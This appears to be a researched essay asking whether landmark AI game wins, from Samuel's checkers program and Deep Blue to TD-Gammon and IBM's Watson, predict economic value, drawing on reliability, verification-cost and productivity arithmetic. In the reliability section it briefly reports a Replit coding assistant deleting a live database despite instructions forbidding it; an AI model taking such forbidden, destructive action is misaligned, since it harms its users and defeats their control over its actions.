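# Do landmark AI game victories predict real-world economic capability?

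## What a game win measures and how a capability becomes economic output

A landmark win in artificial intelligence (AI) is a public result, widely seen as a sign of progress, in which an AI system beats top humans or settles a famous challenge. The best-known examples come from games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. Other programs have beaten champions at checkers, poker, StarCraft and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. More recently, general-purpose models have reached gold-medal scores at mathematics olympiads and settled open mathematical problems.

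Observers have often treated AI game victories as economically significant. Economic capability is the ability to do work well enough, and at a low enough price, that people would buy it. A match against a champion measures performance at one task under one set of rules. Whether a win is also evidence of economic capability depends on how closely skill at one task correlates with skill at others, and on what has to happen before a working system changes what an economy produces.

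### Why people read a win at chess as a sign of wider ability

An employer who learns that a human applicant is very good at one hard mental task has some reason to expect competence at others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too, a pattern now known as the positive manifold. Later researchers found the same pattern across many tests and populations. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), and that factor strongly predicts job performance.

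Chess skill is a weaker signal of general cognitive ability than its reputation suggests. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24, so differences in cognitive ability account for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. The correlation with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was 0.32 in young players, 0.11 in adults and 0.14 in players with an official ranking. Some of that drop may come from comparing people who are all good at chess and all fairly bright. In the five studies that reported a full IQ score, the average was about 120, against 100 in the general population. Grandmasters are therefore probably clever, as many people believe, but mostly because of who takes up chess. Among serious players, a higher rating is poor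 evidence of higher general ability.

A chess program has not gone through any such selection. Deep Blue could not take the other tests, and its engineers could build chess skill without building anything else. Human chess players are also limited by computing power, which machines have in abundance. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this point in slides for a talk. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. In *AI as Normal Technology*, he distinguishes the computational limits that hold people back at chess from the limits that matter in writing, which are intrinsic to the activity, and in medical research, where people lack knowledge.

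Unlike game-playing systems, language models can take many different tests, and their scores tend to rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, covering twelve benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and 96 model configurations that had a score on every one. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or for long jobs with software tools. These four correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another, and they did not form a separate group under a rule that Zhu fixed before the analysis. Unlike Deep Blue's chess results, a general model's exam result therefore carries information about its likely score on a work-like test.

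The pattern may have a different cause in models than in humans. Newer models are better at nearly everything, partly because laboratories set out to make them so, and release date alone accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor. Removing the date trend lowers the factor's share of the common variation only from 74.5% to about 60%. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of text and that laboratories tune them to well-known tests, neither of which has a close parallel in human testing. Krakauer also found the pattern weakening. One factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained for long chains of reasoning appeared. The later group has only four models, too few for a firm conclusion. All of these numbers relate test scores to other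 test scores. Whether the work-like tests measure the abilities they are named for, which psychologists call construct validity, is a separate question, and neither dataset includes revenue or hours saved.

### From a score to output

Before an AI system's ability to do a task shows up in economic output, the system has to do the task reliably in real conditions and cost less than the alternative, including the cost of checking its work. People then have to adopt it and reorganise their work around it. Narayanan pairs stages like these with the evidence that suits each: benchmarks for the underlying method, uplift studies (experiments comparing people who work with and without a tool) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that follows. Passing the bar exam is benchmark evidence, and Narayanan remarks that "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam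 questions all day." Winning a championship match is also benchmark evidence.

Many capable systems have stalled because they are unreliable. AlphaGo made Go history by beating Lee four games to one, but a payroll program that got four payslips in five right would be useless. Systems with the same average success rate can also differ greatly in reliability. Suppose two AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves, step by step) each succeed half the time. Agent A solves the same half of its tasks on every attempt and always fails the other half, while agent B has an even chance on each task at each attempt. A manager can learn which jobs to give agent A, but will have to check everything agent B does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure that distinguishes the two. It is the average across tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where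 *p* is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.

Consistency is one of four properties that Rabanser and colleagues borrow from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They also test whether an agent copes with reworded instructions and failing tools, whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and how much harm it does when it goes wrong. Their examples of harm include a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, which is more harmful than a blunder that loses a chess game. Across 15 models released over 24 months, they found that accuracy rose a good deal but reliability only a little.

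Checking costs money as well. Say a professional charges $100 to write a report, a machine drafts one for $1, and an expert needs $60 worth of time to check and correct the draft. The buyer saves $39, not $99. If checking properly means redoing the analysis, at $110, the machine saves nothing, however high its score. In the theory Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) set out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, but the cost of verifying the result can fall only so far because verification takes human time. They point out that the first AI products to spread widely (chat, images, short pieces of code) were ones whose output a person can judge in seconds. This is consistent with their theory, but they did not test it against products that failed to spread.

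Deployment means regular use of a system outside the laboratory by people who depend on its output. User counts can overstate it because they may include both people who try a tool once and people who work in it all day. Narayanan compares an early figure for US adults using generative AI, 40%, with the share of working hours that involved it, 0.5 to 3.5%. On those numbers, the gain in labour productivity would be about 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

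Productivity, or output per hour worked, often rises only years after an invention, partly because new tools bring their full benefit only when people rearrange the work, as factories had to do for electricity. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gives an example that he credits to Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Mishkin had to write Trammell an email explaining a point and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model might have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to read the draft and memorise its terms before the call, which would have taken longer than writing the email herself. If those two tasks were the whole job, a forecast based on the number of automatable tasks would be that productivity doubles, but the true effect would be zero. Trammell concludes that gains may arrive later than such counts suggest,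 and then more suddenly, once a system can handle both tasks.

### The basic arithmetic

For systems that do get through these stages, economists have a simple way of estimating how much they matter. It goes back to a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies a version of it to AI. In plain words:

gain in productivity ≈ (affected tasks' share of total costs) × (proportional cost saving on those tasks)

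Productivity in this formula is total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If some tasks account for 5% of an economy's spending on production, and a new tool cuts their cost by a fifth, the economy can produce the same output with 1% fewer resources. It can then use the freed resources to produce about 1% more.

Two hypothetical cases show that a machine's skill at a task can matter far less to the economy than the task's share of costs. Suppose a machine does a task flawlessly and at no cost, but the task accounts for only 0.001% of costs. The gain is 0.001%, or $300 million a year in a $30 trillion economy. An office tool that saves 20% on tasks making up 5% of costs produces a gain of 1%, or $300 billion a year, which is a thousand times as much. Improving the first machine could not increase its gain, because it already saves the entire cost of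 its task.

The formula is a first-order approximation, so it works well for small savings but becomes less accurate for large ones. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of roughly 20% over the next ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can automate (19.9%) by an average productivity effect of 175.1% and by labour's share of costs (57%). But a worker who gets 175% more done per hour saves about 64% of the time on each task, and using 64% in the same calculation gives a gain of about 7%. The two methods would give nearly the same result if the time saved were only a few per cent.

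Even when AI makes one task much cheaper, the remaining tasks also limit the overall gain. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls these tasks weak links. For example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix is worth inverting. On this view, growth speeds up greatly only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, so excellent performance at one task adds little while the tasks around it remain slow.

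The arithmetic also leaves out effects that could make its estimate too low. It counts only savings on existing tasks, so it misses new products. Trammell notes that a new good starts with almost no share of GDP, whatever it later becomes, and that no number of horses would have given a medieval Mongol the living standard of a middle-class American today. The arithmetic also omits faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important channels. It says the growth rate of productivity could double if deep learning merely allowed more fields to make discoveries by spending on computing. That doubling is far from certain, but a lasting increase in the growth rate would eventually outweigh any one-off saving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* acknowledges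 that its own estimate also leaves out new kinds of innovation.

Hulten's arithmetic also omits the possibility that the method behind a win may carry over to other tasks, and this omission matters most for game-playing programs. A program that plays a board game perfectly is worth next to nothing by this arithmetic, but it could still be the first working example of a technique that later cuts costs across a large industry. This is the best reason to take landmark wins seriously as economic news, and judging it requires following the methods as well as the programs.

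### Six questions to ask of a landmark win

Six features of a win might distinguish the economically important wins from the rest. I derived them from the stages between score and output and from the arithmetic.

1. Paid output: is the tested output something people already buy? If it is, a good system has customers waiting, and the cost share in Hulten's arithmetic is not close to zero.
2. Given rules and scoring: does the task come with fixed rules and a clear score? In much paid work, deciding what would count as a good result is part of the job.
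3. Cheap practice: can the system practise cheaply and without limit? A program can play millions of games against itself, but it cannot conduct millions of trial lawsuits.
4. Generality: how much did the developers build for this task alone? Whatever fits only one game stays behind when the method moves on.
5. Cost of errors and checking: what do mistakes cost, and how easily can someone catch them? The answer can wipe out the saving, as with the $110 check.
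6. Running cost and delivery: what does one run cost, and does the developer have a channel to users? A match can justify a bill that no customer would pay, and a system that reaches nobody saves nothing.

Nobody has shown that these six features predict outcomes. They come from looking back at a few famous cases, so few that six features could seem to explain the outcomes by chance. Some features may also make a win more relevant to some kinds of work and less relevant to others. Fixed rules and easily repeated practice make a win easier to achieve, and so perhaps a worse guide to work that has neither, but some paid work, such as writing code that must pass automatic tests, has a good deal of both. A fair test of the six features must also include results that made few headlines but spread anyway, because a feature shared by famous failures and obscure successes can't predict which results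 will spread.

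## Chess and backgammon programs, 1950 to 1997

Several founders of AI research expected that a machine would have to think much as people do to play chess well. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the earliest AI programs, suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The same year, in a forecast recorded by the prediction-scoring site AGIRecord, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. Simon had already grouped chess with language translation and engineering design as research "in the same general direction", in a 1957 text quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

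The Russian researcher Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. Geneticists breed fruit flies because they are cheap, multiply fast and inherit traits by the same laws as other animals, so the comparison implies that methods found in chess will work elsewhere. Another passage collected in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* states the hope that chess would prepare the way for "knowledge engineering" as fly breeding had for genetic engineering.

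The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed, arguing in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation that strong players see which part of the board matters and calculate only there, rather than counting through thousands of continuations. If so, a program that wins by counting plays good chess by a different method, which may not work for anything else. Dreyfus was too pessimistic about chess itself, and lost a game to a program in 1967. But John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, came to a similar view of what the programs had achieved. In a remark on the Chessprogramming wiki, McCarthy described grandmaster-level programs as "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding". In *Science* in 1997, McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, producing some science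 but mainly very fast flies.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces. It could adjust the weights from experience. Samuel's paper *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that 8 to 10 hours of machine play were enough for the program to become a better player than Samuel.

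Samuel chose a game because it leaves out many complications of real problems. One of the requirements Samuel listed was definite, known rules, with the comment that "unfortunately, many problems of economic importance do not" satisfy it. Samuel also described two ways to build a learning machine. A randomly connected network trained by reward and punishment might one day become general-purpose, but was far from practical. A program organised to learn one specific thing would work at once, but would need reprogramming for every new use. Samuel took the second option, as did most builders of champion programs for the next forty years.

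The publicity for Samuel's checkers program was less careful. According to an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, IBM's president, Thomas Watson, had the program shown to shareholders in 1956 and predicted that the share price would rise fifteen points, which it did. In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the nation's foremost players. At that point Nealey had not won even the Connecticut championship. Schaeffer checked the game with Chinook, his program that took the checkers title in 1994, and found that it was a draw until Nealey made an elementary blunder. Samuel's program later blundered too. In 1966 it played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight. A year later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel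 wrote that it still could not outplay masters.

By then the 1962 win had misled many people into believing that computers had solved checkers. Schaeffer recalls asking a Canadian funding official in 1992 why the agency had rejected a proposal for research on the game. The official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years before.

### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by tree search, exploring possible continuations and scoring the positions they reached. Suppose the machine has three possible moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and a score of +1 means the machine is ahead by about one pawn. The opponent's best reply is the one that leaves the lowest score, so the machine values each move at that score and plays the move with the highest value.

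| Machine's move | Scores after the three replies | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +4 | The opponent will pick +3, so A is worth +3 |
| B | +1, not needed, not needed | B is worth +1 at most, so A is better |
| C | +6, +2, not needed | C is worth +2 at most, so A is better |

The machine plays A after scoring six positions instead of nine. It can stop examining B once a single reply shows that B is worse than A, because how much worse doesn't matter. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves far more work in a deep tree. Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that it roughly doubles the depth a program can reach, if the program looks at the best moves first. With 38 legal moves per position, a plain search twelve half-moves deep would visit about 9 × 10¹⁸ final positions. Perfectly ordered pruning cuts this to about 6 billion, which would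 shorten the search from 2,300 years to 48 seconds at Deep Blue's speed.

That speed came from 480 special-purpose chips attached to 30 processors of an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial parallel computer. One processor searched the first few half-moves, all 30 took the search further, and the chips searched the last few half-moves. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports an average of 126 million positions per second over the longer searches of the 1997 match, with a peak of 330 million. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves. The software followed forcing sequences, such as a run of checks, to about 40.

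Each chip also scored positions, using about 8,000 features. For example, a rook earned points for standing on a file (a column of the board) with no pawn in its way, and about half as many if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn. That refinement was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. The team set most of the weights by hand, with help from grandmasters. Automated analysis adjusted only the weights of features describing the pawns that shelter the king.

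Grandmasters had prepared Deep Blue's opening book of about 4,000 positions. The program also gave bonuses to moves that strong players had favoured in a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, and it had databases with perfect information on endings with five or fewer pieces. None of the openings prepared specifically for Kasparov came up.

Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. The team then redesigned the chip and spent most of the next year on the scoring function. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997 and never played again. Six games are too few to show that it was the stronger player, as Hsu acknowledged when estimating its rating.

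Almost everything that made the machine good at chess was useless for anything else. The part of the chip that generated moves, which Hsu calls a "silicon chessboard", was an 8 × 8 array of circuits with one cell per square. The features, the opening book and the ending databases all consisted of chess knowledge. Pruning works in other two-player games, and Hsu named Japanese chess as a candidate, but it needs an opponent with opposite aims and a reliable way to score positions. The most reusable engineering was the software that divided one search among hundreds of processors. Campbell and colleagues estimate that it ran at only 8 to 12% efficiency, but they left it largely unchanged between the two matches because improving the chess knowledge helped more.

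### What IBM did with the victory

IBM presented the match as a demonstration of computers for business. IBM's company history *Deep Blue* says the underlying technology helped with drug discovery, financial risk, data mining and genetics, and that customers have widely used the machine's architecture in financial modelling, but it names no product, customer or saving.

If "architecture" means the RS/6000 SP, the claim is true, but the match was not the reason. Bartholomew, Greengard and colleagues, in *Thomas J Watson Research Center IBM Corp Yorktown Heights NY*, a magazine article from the year of the match, note that IBM had not developed the SP to beat Kasparov and that more than 2,800 sites were using similar systems. If "architecture" means the algorithms and custom chips, the only parts made for the match, the claim lacks support, because there is no documented case of a bank or a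 drug company using them.

The win did lead to some reorganisation at IBM, which set up a Deep Computing Institute in 1999. IBM committed more than 120 scientists and technologists in eight laboratories to the institute, according to *Deep Blue Goes Far and Wide* (1999). Its first projects included airline staff scheduling and weather modelling. Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep* reports that airline scheduling problems that had taken hours on a mainframe now took minutes on a laptop. But the institute's director, William Pulleyblank, credited much of the improvement in such problems to faster algorithms. Those algorithms weren't Deep Blue's, because airline scheduling doesn't involve an opponent.

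Blue Gene, the supercomputer project that IBM announced in 1999, is often described as Deep Blue's successor. IBM planned to spend $100 million on a machine with more than a million processors to simulate how proteins fold (The History of Computing Project, *blue gene*). Like Deep Blue, it was an IBM project with "Blue" in its name and many processors working at once, but its design included no chess chips or game search. Other claimed links to Deep Blue are even weaker. Arellano (2006), in *Deep Blue to battle cancer*, called a server used by cancer researchers in Toronto "directly related" to Deep Blue, though it was a later model from IBM's ordinary range. The best-supported transfer is back into chess. According to IBM, the work led to better training tools for players, and a challenger for the 2010 world title used a Blue Gene machine to prepare.

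According to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, IBM refused Kasparov a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue, and one of its two racks went to the National Museum of American History. Hsu planned a start-up to sell a consumer version of the chip, which might have let a desktop computer beat the world champion by 2000, but it never went on sale because ordinary processors were improving too fast. BusinessWeek's *The Age of the Supercomputer* (2007) puts the cost of Deep Blue's general computing capacity at about $550,000 in 1997 and $1,100 ten years later. In 2006 a commercial chess program on a personal computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, without special chips.

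### TD-Gammon

Backgammon's landmark win came in 1979, when a program called BKG beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match, as the program's author recounts in *Backgammon AI*. Dice have a large influence on the result of such a short match. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Gerald Tesauro (1995) rates BKG as about equal to a strong intermediate or weak advanced player. His own program, TD-Gammon, which IBM announced in 1992, was much stronger than BKG but far less famous than Deep Blue would be.

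TD-Gammon learned by self-play. A neural network (a mathematical function with thousands of adjustable weights) estimated the likely result from any position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate for whichever side was to play. After each move it changed its weights by

Δ*w* = α (*Y*ₜ₊₁ − *Y*ₜ) Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇*Y*ₖ

where *Y*ₜ is the estimate at move *t*, the sum runs over all moves *k* up to *t*, and ∇*Y*ₖ is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the estimate at move *k*. If the program puts its chances at 60% and then, one move later, at 70%, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the formula raises it. The number α sets the size of the correction, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of it reaches still earlier positions. At the end of the game the actual result replaces the next estimate, which ties the whole chain of guesses to real wins and losses.

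Tesauro's backgammon network, TD-Gammon, began with random weights and played so badly that some games lasted thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the raw board matched his previous program, which had learned from expert games. The best versions also used features that Tesauro had designed by hand. Against top players, version 1.0 lost by 13 points over 51 games, and version 2.1 lost by one point over 40. Experts changed how they played several opening rolls after seeing its analysis.

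TD-Gammon had almost no market. The Gammon Press notes that its method led to the commercial backgammon programs Jellyfish, Snowie and Extreme Gammon, but their customers were backgammon players. Tesauro suggested robot control and financial trading as further uses, but explained that they would be harder because a computer can simulate backgammon perfectly and generate unlimited practice, whereas a trading program has only a fixed amount of market history. In 2001 *the neural net backgammon programs*, a hobbyist's survey, called attempts to repeat the success in other games "discouraging". Unlike chess, backgammon has dice, which help a program learn by forcing it to explore varied positions and by making the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next.

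Hansen Hsu (2020) traces many of AlphaGo's reinforcement learning techniques back to TD-Gammon in *AI and Play, Part 2*, a history for the Computer History Museum. The fruit fly comparison fits TD-Gammon much better than Deep Blue, but that took more than twenty years to become clear. An earlier observer could reasonably have concluded that TD-Gammon's method suited backgammon and little else.

### Systems at work in the 1990s

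While IBM was preparing Deep Blue to play Kasparov, a neural network was already reading cheques for banks. Americans wrote about 50 billion cheques a year, and clerks typed in the amounts. The system, built at AT&T by Yann LeCun, Léon Bottou and others, found the amount on the cheque and cut the writing into fragments, each of which might be a whole digit or part of one. A convolutional network, which looks for the same small visual patterns across an image, scored each plausible grouping of fragments. The system then picked the best-scoring sequence that made a valid amount.

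Banks considered a cheque reader like this one worth buying once it could read half of all cheques with less than 1% errors and pass the rest to clerks, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998). In 1997 it was reading millions of cheques a month, according to *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, 1997). A year later it was reading several million a day. A popular claim, repeated by Active Archives in text adapted from Wikipedia, is that it read over 10% of all US cheques around 2000. That would be about 20 million per working day, so the claim can be right only if use kept growing quickly.

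Banks also used neural networks to detect card fraud. In 1992 the San Diego company HNC Software began selling Falcon, which scores each card payment by how suspicious it looks given the cardholder's usual spending. Bank staff then investigate the payments with high scores. By the end of the decade, HNC said it monitored hundreds of millions of accounts.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* describes DART, a US military logistics planner that used older techniques of automated planning and scheduling. During the Gulf crisis of 1991, DART planned transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced in hours plans that had previously taken weeks. DARPA, the defence research agency that funded it, said that this one application more than repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. DARPA was judging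 its own spending, but even a heavily discounted version of its claim exceeds any benefit documented for Deep Blue.

These systems were still small next to a national economy. If the cheque reader handled three million cheques a day and each one saved a clerk five seconds, it saved about 4,200 hours a day, the work of some 520 people. At $15 an hour, that is $16 million a year, in a US economy then worth about $9 trillion. Savings on this scale would not have been visible in national productivity, so they cannot explain the productivity surge of the late 1990s.

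### Moravec's paradox

Many researchers drew a lesson from this period that the roboticist Hans Moravec had stated in *Mind Children* (1988). It was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but hard or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these feel effortless to people although they require enormous computation. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels hard because people are not very good at it. In 1990 another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that general AI had to be grounded in the physical world, which any game simplifies.

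If the paradox holds, a win at chess is poor evidence about jobs that involve seeing and handling things, which in the 1990s included most manual work. But the paradox is a generalisation from experience, not a measured law, and it concerns how hard a task is for a machine, not whether anybody will pay for it. Reading handwriting is a perceptual task, yet the cheque reader made money because cheque amounts are short and standardised, and a clerk could take over whenever the system's confidence was low.

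### Deep Blue and the cheque reader compared

The six features from the previous section separate these two systems fairly well.

| Feature | Deep Blue | Cheque reader |
|---|---|---|
| Paid output | None beyond the spectacle | Banks already paid clerks for the same work |
| Given rules and scoring | Complete | A clear right answer, but no rules for handwriting |
| Cheap practice | Available, though the team mostly tuned by hand | Limited by the supply of labelled images |
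| Generality | Chips and knowledge for chess only | A product for cheques, built on a reusable kind of network |
| Cost of errors and checking | A lost game | A wrong payment, but clerks handled the doubtful cases |
| Running cost and delivery | A supercomputer and 480 custom chips for six games | Sold to banks through NCR and other suppliers |

Deep Blue beats the cheque reader only on fixed rules and easy practice. The cheque reader's advantages are an existing buyer, a cheap way to deal with mistakes and a supplier that banks already used. TD-Gammon would do about as badly as Deep Blue on most rows of the table, including paid output. It was more general than Deep Blue, though, because the formula that adjusted its weights contains nothing about backgammon.

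## A quiz show, road races and image recognition, 2004 to 2016

IBM wanted its next contest to be as famous as Deep Blue's match but closer to its business. Companies keep much of what they know in written documents, but an employee searching them for one fact usually gets a long list of results. To win at *Jeopardy!*, a machine would have to find single facts in ordinary text. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) listed health care, compliance and customer support among the fields where the same technology might help.

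Three other public contests of the period also set tasks with an obvious use: the US military's races for driverless vehicles, Netflix's prize for predicting film ratings, and the ImageNet challenge in recognising photographs. The practical results varied widely. The ImageNet winner's method was in a consumer product within a year, while driverless cars didn't start carrying the general public until thirteen years after the last race. Netflix never used its winning entry, and IBM sold the health business it had built on Watson's fame.

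### How Watson answered a clue

On *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue and three players compete to buzz in first. Players gain the clue's value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. Ferrucci's team at IBM first spent four weeks adapting the company's existing question-answering system. It was one of the best of its day, but the adapted version got 13% of clues right. The team replaced it with DeepQA, which worked in four steps and combined more than 100 techniques without relying on any single one.

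1. Question analysis. The software parsed the clue and looked for a word giving the type of answer, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. It also split up compound clues. One asked which of the four countries without US diplomatic relations lay farthest north, so Watson had to find the four countries before it could compare them.
2. Candidate answers. Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles and collected several hundred possible answers. For 85% of clues the right answer was among the top 250. If the search missed it, no later step could recover it.
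3. Evidence scoring. A quick filter cut the list to about 100. Watson then searched again with each candidate added to the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the passages it found. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Counting shared words gave Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but a program that compared the grammar of the two sentences favoured Nixon.
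4. Confidence. A statistical model, fitted to old clues with known answers, combined the scores into a probability that the best candidate was right. Watson buzzed only if this probability passed a threshold.

If a right answer gains *b* points and a wrong one loses *c*, answering with confidence *p* gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* points on average. This is positive when *p* is above *c*/(*b* + *c*), which is therefore the threshold for answering. On *Jeopardy!* the gain and the loss are equal, so the threshold is 50%, before allowing for the other players and the state of the game.

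By 2010, Watson got about 85% of clues right when it answered only the 70% it was most confident about. Ken Jennings answered 62% of the clues during his 74-game winning streak and got 92% of those right. Early versions of Watson took two hours per clue on one processor, and the team cut this to three to five seconds by spreading the work over 2,500 cores.

Watson won the televised match in February 2011 with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter, another champion. Part of the margin came from Watson's speed on the buzzer. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, reports that Watson could press in as little as 10 milliseconds when its confidence was high, and that in one round it beat both men to 24 of 30 clues. Ferrucci and colleagues had already pointed out that one or two games are too few to measure how well a system answers questions. Their tests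 on thousands of old clues were much better evidence, and also put Watson at the level of past winners.

### Watson in cancer care

The day after the last episode, IBM and Nuance announced that they expected to sell their first health care products in 18 to 24 months (*IBM to Collaborate with Nuance to Apply IBM's 'Watson' Analytics Technology*, 2011). Ferrucci had warned colleagues that his team had engineered Watson to find word patterns for a trivia game and that it might fail a reading test for seven-year-olds, but this "wasn't the marketing message," he told Lohr (*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*, 2021).

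IBM had some evidence that DeepQA would work on other tasks. Ferrucci's team had tried it on questions from TREC, a long-running research competition in text search. It got 51% right in its *Jeopardy!* form and 67% after the researchers added components suited to TREC and retrained the final ranking. Two older systems designed for TREC had scored below 50% there and below 15% on *Jeopardy!* clues. DeepQA was therefore far more general than Deep Blue. But like *Jeopardy!*, TREC consisted of short factual questions with answers somewhere in a collection of documents, so the experiment was poor evidence of how well DeepQA would choose treatments.

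The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted a bedside adviser that would read a patient's records and the research literature and recommend a treatment. The center gave up in 2016 after four years and $62 million. According to CIO's *Texas hospital struggles make IBM Watson cure cancer*, almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all of it without board approval. Fierce Biotech's *Clouded by MD Anderson audit, IBM Watson unveils new partnerships* reports that university auditors found the system was still not in clinical use in September 2016.

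Management caused some of this. The hospital switched the project from leukaemia to lung cancer midway and did not tie its payments to results, according to Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017). It also changed its medical records software, and Watson could not read the new records. Better management might have avoided those problems, but there was also a technical one. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, said that doctors' notes are full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes, and that teaching a machine to read them proved much harder than anyone had thought.

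A separate product, Watson for Oncology, reached more hospitals. IBM developed it with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT reprinted in Scientific American, reported that the product searched the literature for articles to show beside its advice. The advice itself came entirely from what a couple of dozen Sloan Kettering doctors had taught it, so the product had less in common with the quiz champion than its name suggested.

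Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured how often it agreed with doctors. The rate was about 33% at a hospital in Denmark, which decided not to buy it, and as high as 96% for some cancers elsewhere. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. A system that always agrees with the local oncologists does not improve their decisions, and when it disagrees, someone still has to determine which recommendation was right.

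In 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" cancer treatment recommendations by Watson. In one example, Watson suggested giving a severely bleeding patient a drug that can cause fatal bleeding (Nextgov, *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments*, 2018). According to the documents, the cause was training on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). No patients were harmed (Morris, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, 2018). By that summer more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or shrunk their cancer projects with Watson, according to a *Wall Street Journal* count cited in Healthcare IT News (*IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*).

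IBM disputed much of this. It said that the MD Anderson audit had examined purchasing, not the value of the system, and that the same audit credited Watson with 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions. Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) carried a statement in which John Kelly, a senior vice president, complained that press reports distorted and ignored facts. Some customers were pleased. At Manipal Hospitals in India, a board of 20 doctors could discuss only one case in six, and Watson matched the board's advice for the vast majority of patients. A hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists followed Watson's suggestions nearly every time. The person who reported this worked for the hospital's majority owner, and nobody had measured how the patients fared. Still, general practitioners could plausibly gain from a New York specialist's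 opinion.

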